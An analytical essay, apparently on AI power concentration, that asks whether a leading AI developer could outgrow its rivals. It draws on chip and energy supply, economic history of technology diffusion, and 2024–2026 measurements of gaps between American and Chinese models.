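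According to Park, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year. Yet Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Better chips must account for much of the difference, along with a shift of production towards advanced chips and AI customers. That shift can't continue once AI takes nearly all the advanced capacity.

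Building more capacity takes time. Zhang reports in the Chinese article *TSMC Earnings Call* that an additional Tainan plant TSMC announced in October 2026 should start mass production in the first half of 2028. A second plant in Arizona is already built, but TSMC is still installing equipment and expects production to start in the third quarter of 2027. If a leader's software doubled in efficiency every three months, it would double at least five times between the announcement of the Tainan plant and the start of mass production there.

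New plants also need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that the company now says this will not fully meet demand and is looking for ways to expand further.

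Finished chips then have to be packaged with fast memory. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that TSMC's packaging lines were also short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Equipment for new lines takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's earlier *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). The memory comes mostly from two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (closelooknet, 2026), an anonymous analysis, puts their combined market share at about 88 percent.

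Data centres also need large amounts of power. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027. Electricity is a weaker limit in China. TIME reports that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and that the current limit on its AI developers is chips. If China obtained many more chips, it might be able to power them sooner than its American rivals could.

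### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to do the same number of calculations per second. The table gives its estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025, taken from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
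| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

By the median estimates, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. If only chips mattered, no developer in this group could have outpaced the next by much. But these figures cover all uses, and OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers. A developer could therefore speed up its research considerably by selling less.

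The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Cloud companies own most of the rest, as well as most of what OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An AI faction that rented its chips could lose them if the owner ended the lease, however good its software was.

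AI computing power is divided much less evenly between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts China's share lower, at just over 5 percent, because it counts what Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips.

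### Does scarcity level the field or protect the leader?

A supplier that sells to everyone can keep any one rival from pulling far ahead. TSMC makes chips for competing companies, and Zhang quotes its chief executive as wanting all the business it can get. If each faction received a fixed share of the output, all the factions would grow at the supplier's rate, and a leader could not use better software to make its hardware grow faster.

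But suppliers usually sell to whoever pays most, and better software makes a chip worth more to its owner. Suppose a chip would earn $60,000 for the leader and $30,000 for a rival. At any price in between, only the leader will buy. Scarcity can widen a gap this way in the RAND model, where the leader's higher income buys it more hardware. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, and TSMC has reportedly considered raising the price of its CoWoS chip packaging by 20 percent (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

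Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then agreed to pay its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of another. xAI gave up hardware it could have used to compete, because Anthropic could pay more for it. Companies can accept such a trade because they mostly want money. A rival AI faction that expected the leader to use the chips against it would have good reason to refuse.

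A leader can gain in this way only until there is little left to buy. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers together have 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their computing power can grow hardly any faster than world production. For them to keep quadrupling it, investment in chips and data centres would have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Scarcity could let a leader take most of its rivals' supply and then slow the leader's growth, without returning any of that supply to the rivals.

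Forethought's essay on countries outgrowing the world argues that after AGI, thinking would be abundant, while factories, machines and raw materials would be scarce. Most of these are outside the United States, so American AI systems might tell workers in Germany how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. If several AI companies competed for this business, the German factory owners could keep most of the gains. An AI company with no competitors could charge far more and might eventually buy the factories. The existing spread of physical capital therefore protects weaker parties best when at least two factions can offer roughly the same intelligence.

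Governments can also decide who gets scarce hardware. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei cannot get foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, supports the controls and says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

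The controls have gaps, some of them deliberate. Since January 2026 the United States has considered licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that this could allow exports of up to one million chips. Money also limits Chinese developers. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with plans by four American companies to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. The American companies' plans average about nine times as much per company per year, so part of China's hardware gap would probably remain if the controls ended.

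An AI faction can't pass an export law, but it could cut off its rivals by controlling one of the few companies they all depend on, or by persuading a government to do it. ASML and TSMC have no close substitutes, so a small faction that controlled either one could stop a much richer faction from growing.

### Could one company build more than the rest of the world?

A leader could stop depending on existing suppliers by building its own industry. In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson asks what a single AI company would need to outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. The first company to automate its research might gain a temporary lead, then protect it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. It would then control nearly all the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality, but very little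 of its physical capital.

The rest of the world has productive physical capital worth about $400 trillion. Even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not buy more than a small part of it. Davidson therefore imagines that the company acquires $1 trillion of machinery that can build copies of itself. After nine doublings it would have

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else combined. Davidson generously gives the company nine more months before a competitor matches its AI, so the machinery would have to double every month.

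Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that speed, the company would have only $1.7 trillion of capital after nine months, and it would need roughly nine years to overtake the rest of the world if everyone else's capital grew by 3 percent a year. Starting with $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion would shorten that by only about three and a half years. The speed of growth and the length of the monopoly both matter far more than the starting amount. If the monopoly lasted two years instead of nine months, the company could overtake the rest of the world in that time even if its machinery took nearly three months to double.

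Davidson has since become less sceptical, because the company would be using AI from after a software intelligence explosion. That AI would be far more capable than the first AGI and might design machinery that doubles much faster. But this assumes that a lack of chips wouldn't stall the software explosion, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates disagree on whether it would. The machinery would also need materials and energy, and a government would have strong security reasons to step in before a company acquired so much industry. Davidson concludes that the outcome is unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

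AI factions resemble such a company more than a country, because they would probably begin with software and rented chips rather than mines and factories. A faction that no government could restrain would avoid one of Davidson's obstacles, but it would still have to double its machinery eight or nine times before its rivals caught up.

### Claiming the energy of the Sun

Forethought's second route to dominance is to take resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A civilisation that could collect the rest in space might increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. Whoever controlled most of that energy would dominate the economy, whatever happened to the factories on Earth.

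A faction could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to claim most of a limited resource. Suppose two factions have equal resources, but the leader produces 90 percent of their combined output because its technology is nine times as good. If technology eventually reaches a limit, the follower will catch up and their outputs will be equal. But if the leader first uses its advantage to claim 90 percent of the solar system's energy, it will still produce about 90 percent of the output once the follower has the same technology, because no energy will be left for the follower to claim.

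In this example the leader takes new resources only in proportion to its output. Davidson leaves open whether it could take more than that, in which case a country with 60 percent of world output might end up with over 90 percent of the solar system. Other countries would foresee the danger and might try to stop the leader, which could try to reassure them by credibly committing to respect their sovereignty.

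If nobody interferes, the leader's final share of solar collectors depends on how fast they can multiply. Suppose two factions each launch one machine that gathers solar energy and builds copies of itself, and the leader launches six months earlier. When the machines run out of room, the leader will have about 59 percent of them if they double every year, and more than 98 percent if they double every month.

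## What past technological leads suggest about catching up

A follower can copy what a leader had to discover. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the early 1950s that this let poor countries industrialise faster than Britain had. They could buy or imitate the newest machines without paying for the failed designs that came before, and the further behind they were, the more there was to copy. But they also had to make up for what they lacked, such as capital. In Germany large banks raised the money for heavy industry, and in Russia, which was poorer, the state did.

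In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps put a similar idea into a formula:

follower's growth rate = φ·(T/A − 1)

T is the best technology anyone has, and A is the technology the follower uses. φ (phi) measures the follower's ability to understand and use other people's inventions, which economists now call absorptive capacity. Nelson and Phelps thought this ability came mainly from education.

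As in Gan's model, the relative gap settles where copying lets the follower improve as fast as the best technology. If the best technology improves at a steady rate g and φ is the rate of copying, the best technology ends up 1 + g/φ times as good as the follower's. With g and φ both at 2 percent a year, the ratio is two. If g rises to 40 percent while φ stays at 2 percent, the ratio rises to 21, but if φ also rises to 40 percent, it stays at two. Past rates of catching up are therefore a good guide to AI factions only if copying speeds up about as much as invention does.

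### How long technologies take to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years.

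Records often don't show when a technology first reached a country, so Comin and Mestieri infer the date from how its use grows. Growth is fast at first and then settles down, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply probably started later than one where it has settled. The method gave plausible and precise dates for about two thirds of country-technology pairs.

The table gives some of their results. The last column shows how intensively the average country uses a technology relative to Western countries, after adjusting for the size of the economy and when the technology arrived.

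| Technology | Invented | Average lag | Intensity of use relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 years | 72% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Lags have shrunk everywhere, and faster outside the West. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology narrowed by about 4 percent a year. They narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

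More recent data continue the trend, with exceptions. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) puts the average lag at seven years for 3G mobile networks and two years for 4G. For solar power it was 56 years, counted from the first silicon cell in 1954. Much of that delay must have been due to the high price of solar cells, which held back rich countries too. A long lag therefore doesn't always mean that followers were slow to copy.

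These countries also mostly bought the technology. A country can adopt 4G within two years because foreign companies will sell it the equipment, which is much easier than learning to make it. An AI faction whose rival refuses to sell would have to develop its own technology, and the lags in the table probably understate how long that takes.

### Why incomes diverged anyway

In 1800, income per head was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali. Today it is about 25 times as high. The earlier ratio is rough, because it relies on estimates for West Africa as a whole. The gap widened even as railways, electricity and mobile phones spread to Mali. For the ratio to rise fivefold, Britain's income per head had to grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali's.

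Comin and Mestieri attribute much of this kind of divergence to how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. Between 1820 and 2000, average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 to 7.2 times the average elsewhere. In their model, differences in how technology spread account for about three quarters of that increase. Late arrival explains a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth. However, the historical classification they use counts Japan, one of the most successful followers, as Western, which makes the divergence look somewhat larger.

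As with leads measured in months, a shorter delay can leave a follower proportionally further behind if the leader grows faster. A country 100 years behind a leader that grows by 0.3 percent a year has about three quarters of the leader's income, while a country 40 years behind a leader that grows by 2 percent a year has less than half.

Slow copying may explain only part of the widening gap. France conquered what is now Mali in the late nineteenth century and ruled it until 1960. Colonial rule may have kept Mali poorer than it would otherwise have been, so the gap may also have widened because of what France did with its lead. AI factions could face the same problem, since a leader might stop its rivals from catching up long before it could destroy them.

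### How fast incomes converge

The best-known estimate is that poor economies close about 2 percent of their gap with rich ones each year, which halves the gap in about 35 years. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992), in *Convergence*, found this rate among American states, using data going back to 1840. They found roughly the same rate among 73 regions of seven European countries since 1950.

This pattern did not hold across 98 countries from 1960 to 1985, where the richer ones grew slightly faster. Convergence of about 2 percent a year reappeared only when Barro and Sala-i-Martin compared countries with similar schooling, government spending, political stability and market distortions. Each country seemed to be approaching an income level set by its own conditions, which could be far below the leader's. If sub-Saharan African countries had been approaching the American level at the usual rate,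 they would have grown by more than 6 percent a year. They grew by 0.8 percent, while the United States grew by about 2 percent.

Poor countries gained on rich ones for a while, but very slowly. In *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021) found that poor countries in general had been catching up since the mid-1990s, even without adjusting for differences in schooling or institutions. They report that American income per head was 17 times India's in 1950 and nearly 30 times in 1990, but only nine times in 2017. *Converging to Convergence* adds that policies, institutions and education had become more alike over the same period. At the pace of 2000 to 2019, however, the average developing country would need about 170 years to close half of its gap with rich countries.

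In their January 2026 article *We Were Wrong About Convergence*, Patel and colleagues withdrew their earlier conclusion. *The End of Convergence*, a November 2026 report from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the developing world as falling behind again. It attributes the earlier growth to commodity booms, foreign capital and a larger role in global supply chains, and argues that trade barriers and security concerns are closing off that route. A few decades of convergence evidently did not establish a lasting trend.

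In the 2021 data, middle-income countries grew faster than both rich countries and the poorest ones, even though the poorest had the most to copy. The poorest countries may have been too far behind to use what was available, like Bostrom's cyclist, who loses the leader's shelter by dropping too far back. But they also tended to have worse governments and more wars, so the comparison can't show that being far behind was itself the obstacle.

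### Was it copying at all?

Poor economies can catch up without copying richer ones. A country with few machines gains more from its next machine than a country that already has plenty, so the same rate of investment makes the poorer country grow faster. Barro and Sala-i-Martin used this model to explain convergence, though they acknowledged that imitation could contribute and that their data couldn't separate the two effects.

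In their model, the speed of catching up depends on capital's share of income. With a capital share of 35 percent and typical values for the other parameters, a gap would halve in 5.5 years. Counting education as capital raises the share to 80 percent, and the gap would then take 27 years to halve, which fits the data much better. At 100 percent, the gap would never close.

Verma (2024) found that incomes in countries outside sub-Saharan Africa converged between 1980 and 2019, and that investment and education accounted for all of the long-run convergence. Over the same period, these countries moved further apart in productivity, the output they got from given amounts of capital and skill.

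Full automation would weaken the historical case for expecting AI factions to stay close. Once AI and robots do all the work, the workers are capital too. Capital's share of income is then effectively 100 percent, and a faction with few chips no longer gets more from its next chip than a faction with many. Larger gains from added capital in countries that had little of it did most to close income gaps between countries. Without that advantage, factions that fell behind would have to rely on copying to catch up.

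### Japan, South Korea and China

Some followers did catch up quickly. Forethought cites Japan and China as countries that grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. By 2022, income per head in Japan and South Korea was more than half the American level, and in China it was roughly a third.

Japan and South Korea had help from the leader, the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations lists military protection, aid, military orders, technology and access to the American market. The United States also let both countries shield their industries from competition, because it wanted strong allies in the Cold War. According to AlphaGalileo's *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically*, American aid to South Korea from 1953 to 1961 exceeded the World Bank's total lending to independent Third World countries in those years.

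Help alone was not enough, since many other countries received aid without industrialising. The Council on Foreign Relations also credits capable governments and disciplined industrial policy. Gerschenkron's condition seems to have held, because the state supplied what private industry could not yet provide.

After 1978, China gained access to foreign investment and export markets, though it was never an American ally of this kind. For most of the time since, foreign companies have had good commercial reasons to build factories there, and their governments have mostly let them. Companies that wanted to sell to China's huge market also had a reason to accept its terms, including sharing technology with local partners.

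None of the three faced a leader that was determined from the start to stop it from catching up. A leading AI faction might still help a weaker one if it needed an ally against a rival, as the United States needed Japan and South Korea. It would have less reason to help once no rival threatened it. Weaker factions could therefore keep receiving technology while there are several strong factions, but a single dominant faction could deny it to them.

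### Copying weapons

Military technology is a harder test of catching up, because leaders try to keep it secret. The Soviet atomic bomb is the usual example of fast copying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945. The Soviets tested their first bomb, which closely followed that design, in August 1949. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

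The Soviet Union took longer to build its first atomic bomb than the United States had. The Manhattan Project took about three years from 1942 to its first test, while the Soviet crash programme took four from August 1945. Soviet engineers had the design early on, but they still had to find uranium, purify it and build a reactor to turn it into plutonium. Their first production reactor started only in 1948. The country was also poorer and had just lost much of its industry in the war. Historians usually credit espionage with saving a year or two.

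The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying weapons has since become much harder. A military aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. These parts can interfere with one another in ways that engineers discover only by building and testing, and much of what they learn is never written down, so spies can't steal it from documents. Ordinary industrial skills also help less than they used to, because advanced weapons need materials, tools and experience with few civilian uses.

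Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships to match Britain's newest within a few years, using the steel and engineering industries it already had. China had far more access to foreign technology than Germany did and spied extensively on American aircraft programmes, yet it struggled to match the F-22 stealth fighter. China's J-20 fighter entered service about 12 years after the F-22 and at first relied on Russian engines.

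Two cases can't establish a general trend. A stealth fighter is also among the hardest weapons to copy, whereas simple armed drones have spread to many poor states and rebel groups. China has since fitted its own engines to the J-20. Complexity seems to have delayed China by a decade or two without stopping it, and China could tolerate the delay because nobody attacked it in the meantime.

### What carries over to AI factions

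Historical rates of catch-up are far too slow to keep a fast-growing leader from pulling away. In the earlier toy model of spillover, a lead widens once growth outpaces catch-up. If followers closed 4 percent of the gap each year, as in Comin and colleagues' study of technology use, and nothing else spilled over, a lead would widen once both factions grew by more than 4 percent a year. Even if half of each faction's advance helped the other, the threshold would be only 12 percent. An AI-driven economy that doubled every year or so, as some forecasts suggest, would grow far faster than that.

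But there are good reasons to expect AI to be copied faster. Anyone who obtains a finished model can run it on suitable chips at once, and copying the file costs almost nothing. A country that imported machines in 1900 might have waited a generation for enough trained engineers, but every copy of a model has the original's skills from the start. In Nelson and Phelps's terms, φ could rise along with g. In some cases, AI developers already copy one another within months.

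Gilli and Gilli's argument would still apply to making the next model. A stolen model gives a follower today's abilities, but not necessarily the training data, the records of failed experiments or the practical experience of keeping a huge training run going. A capable model could help the follower rediscover some of this, but testing the model's ideas would take time and computing power, and the leader could use that time to move further ahead.

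The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing countries must not only import AI tools but also adapt them to local languages and institutions, and build skills and infrastructure. An AI faction could probably skip most of the adaptation, since it has no schools to reform or officials to persuade, but it would still need the infrastructure. A faction with the leader's best model but a tenth of the leader's chips would have the same technology but could use it much less, like a country with few telephones.

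The Soviet atomic bomb is probably the closest precedent, because the Soviet Union had the design almost immediately and spent the next four years on materials and plants. Four years is a short delay when an economy grows by the usual few percent a year, but a leader whose output doubled every year would grow 16-fold in that time.

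## Measured gaps between AI developers, 2024 to 2026

AI developers have matched each other's models far faster than countries copied railways or atomic bombs. Several groups now measure the gap between developers, though they disagree about its size and sometimes about whether it is shrinking.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), one of the largest studies, covers 422 models from 59 organisations. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. LM Arena uses the votes to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their comparisons.

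Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top-ranked model's lead over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 percent, over the 20th by 61 percent and over the 50th by 66 percent. If the 10th-ranked model started 100 points behind, the top model's expected share of wins against it fell from 64 to 57 percent.

Part of this may reflect a longer list of models. A model that ranks 50th out of 100 is average, while one that ranks 50th out of 400 is in the top eighth. The gap to 50th place can therefore shrink as developers add models, even if nobody catches up. Raman and colleagues also counted developers, and found that the number with a model within 100 points of the leader had risen 2.4-fold. Newcomers may account for some of that rise too, but a newcomer close behind the leader can help balance the leader as well as an old rival can.

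Usage also became less concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This number is lower when shares are more unequal. Four developers with equal traffic count as four, but if one has 85 percent and the others 5 percent each, they count as 1.4. These data show no sign of a leader that attracts ever more users and learns ever more from them, though OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use.

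### Do developers improve most where they lag?

Raman and colleagues also tested whether developers that are further behind improve more afterwards. For 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top model, they compared the developer's gain in each of eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, with its earlier gap to the best rival. After adjusting for each developer's usual gain in a category and the typical gain that quarter, they found that a gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. For releases in 2026 alone, the figure was 8.5 points.

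Chance errors could produce a similar pattern. If a model's rating is too low by chance, its gap and its successor's gain both look too large. To measure this effect, Raman and colleagues split about 116,000 votes at random into two halves and compared the resulting ratings. Chance alone produced only about 1 point of extra improvement for each 10 points of gap.

The timing of releases could also mislead. A developer that waits longer than usual falls further behind and then makes a bigger jump, even if it never gains on the leader over the whole cycle. Comparing categories within a single release removes this problem, since the wait is the same for every category, and raises the figure to 9.5 points. But this comparison shows only that developers improve their weakest categories, which they could do while staying just as far behind overall.

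A further test compared models that started at the same level but faced rivals of different strength. A stronger rival did not predict a better successor, so gaps closed mostly when the follower had been unusually weak, not when a rival had just pulled far ahead. Followers may still have learned from leaders, because the test leaves out any improvement that raised everyone's ratings in the same quarter.

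### The catch-up condition

The paper also contains a mathematical model of when such gaps disappear. With one follower and one category, its catch-up condition is

follower's gain per period ≥ β × (gap to the leader)

where β is some fixed number above zero. With many developers and categories, the condition applies to a weighted total, so some followers can miss it if others do better.

This condition alone does not close the gap. As in Gan's model of copying, the gap stops changing once the follower gains as much as the leader, so it disappears only if the leader's gains dwindle. Raman and colleagues assume that the leader's gains do dwindle, because each further unit of investment eventually adds almost nothing to capability. If the follower gains exactly a tenth of the gap each month, the gap eventually shrinks from 20 points to 2 when the leader's monthly gain falls from 2 points to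 0.2.

Raman and colleagues also derive circumstances in which followers would meet the condition:

β = p·μ / (M + p·μ)

Here p is the least that a small improvement adds to a developer's win rate, μ measures how much room for improvement a follower has relative to its gap, and M is the upper limit on how steeply the cost of investment rises. If M is nine times p·μ, the follower gains at least a tenth of the gap each period. The assumption about μ fails if a developer, like Bostrom's cyclist, is far behind and still gets little from further investment.

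The theorem assumes the diminishing returns that believers in runaway leads expect AI to overcome, so it can't settle whether leads run away. Raman and colleagues also acknowledge that the data don't show that competition caused the convergence.

### How many months behind?

Other groups measure the gap in time. Many of their estimates cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest of these are mostly Chinese, while the strongest closed models are American. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the following lags behind the best closed models.

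| Published | Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

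AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the gap in cyber skills between open-weight models and the leading models had narrowed. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind.

The software organisation Mozilla put the overall gap at about 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla based this estimate on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's.

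Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, estimates the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports its estimate that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had lowered its estimate to about 3 percent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

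The highest recent figure is a forecast from Ahmed (2026), who warned in late November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and American efforts to stop distillation. This is consistent with the four-month lag measured in September, because an American rule that took effect on 19 November now restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had already fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model. Its rival Moonshot expected to need a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power.

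### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *Prediction*, a June 2026 blog post by the company Doubleword, compared open and closed models on 18 benchmarks. It reports that the lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately. The average stayed just under five months throughout. An index weighted heavily toward coding would therefore show followers catching up quickly, while a broader one might show no change.

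Carey writes in the July *Mozilla Report* that open models matched closed ones in coding, general knowledge and following instructions. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of AI agents, the best open model scored 67.9 percent, compared with 83.4 percent for GPT-5.5.

Developers can also prepare for tests they know. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the website LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The private results may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers often access open models through outside companies that may not run them at full quality.

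Human users' votes may measure something different again. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents trained models using human feedback. The models' ratings rose by a median of 28 points while their benchmark results hardly changed, and the two changes were unrelated. The model that gained most also began giving answers about eight times as long. Followers might therefore close a gap on LM Arena partly by learning what voters like, without improving as much at harder skills.

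The same gap can also look different in months than in points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that a closed model had first reached only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. By September, Mozilla found the best open model only three points behind the leader on the same company's index. Between those two measurements, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes as a noticeable jump over earlier Chinese models.

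The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports is ambiguous in the same way. Epoch AI equates it with 8 points on the ECI, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart.

A developer's lag also grows between its releases. Suppose Moonshot releases a model every six months, and each one matches what the leader had five months earlier. Moonshot's lag then rises from five months on release day to 11 just before the next release, and averages eight. If it released such a model only once a year, its lag would average 11 months.

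Percentage gaps can also mislead because many scales have no natural zero. Suppose two models have Elo ratings of 1,500 and 1,460, a gap of 2.7 percent. If the website subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the gap would become 8 percent, but the better model would still win 56 percent of comparisons. A shrinking percentage gap can be informative if the scale stays the same, but a 3 percent gap on one index can't be compared with a 6 percent gap on another.

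Finally, outsiders can usually test only public models. METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic rose when it included the company's unreleased models. If a leader keeps its best model private for three months while followers release theirs at once, a public lag of four months means a real lag of seven. Followers may hold models back too, and if they wait longer than the leader, the public lag overstates the real one.

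### A narrow gap in scores and a wide gap in resources

When a test has a maximum score, two models' scores can converge even as the gap in their capabilities grows. Suppose a model with capability C answers a share C/(1 + C) of the questions correctly. A leader with a capability of 4 scores 80 percent, and a follower with a capability of 1 scores 50 percent. Later the leader's capability reaches 200 and the follower's reaches 25. The leader is now eight times as capable as the follower, up from four times, but they score 99.5 and 96.2 percent. The gap in scores has shrunk from 30 percentage points to about 3.

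Scores on real tests quickly approach the maximum. On Epoch AI's furniture test, scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. A leader at 80 percent can gain at most 20 points, while followers have more room to rise.

In March 2026, Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. The reported gap in resources is much larger. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports from the same index that private investment in American AI had reached $285.9 billion. The Next Web (2026) puts the ratio of American to Chinese spending at 23 to 1, though it suggests the real difference may be smaller. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power.

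Chinese developers evidently achieved a lot with little money, which supports the view that followers can manage with less of it. But a test normally measures how well one copy of a model answers a question, so test scores don't reflect how many copies each side can run or how many ideas it can try out for its next model.

### Who has been in first place?

Scores published by Epoch AI show that first place among AI developers changed hands at least six times between December 2024, when OpenAI led with o1, and April 2026. A runaway lead should eventually stop these changes and leave one developer permanently in front.

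| Date | New leader on the ECI | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |

Google DeepMind took first place three times, each time for less than a month and for less than two months in total. OpenAI led for most of the rest of the period. The leader can therefore change often even when one developer is ahead nearly all the time.

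Some of the changes may not be real, because the leaders' scores were often too close for the index to separate. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, scored 0.7 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, but the uncertainty range for each model was more than ten points wide.

By June 2026, Anthropic had taken the lead on Artificial Analysis's index with Claude Fable 5. By September, another closed model led it by about one point. A developer that had not led the ECI in the previous year and a half could therefore still take the lead.

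Whether a Chinese developer has ever led depends on the test. According to China Daily, Stanford's AI Index found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. A follower that tops one ranking may have caught up overall, or only in the skills that ranking measures.

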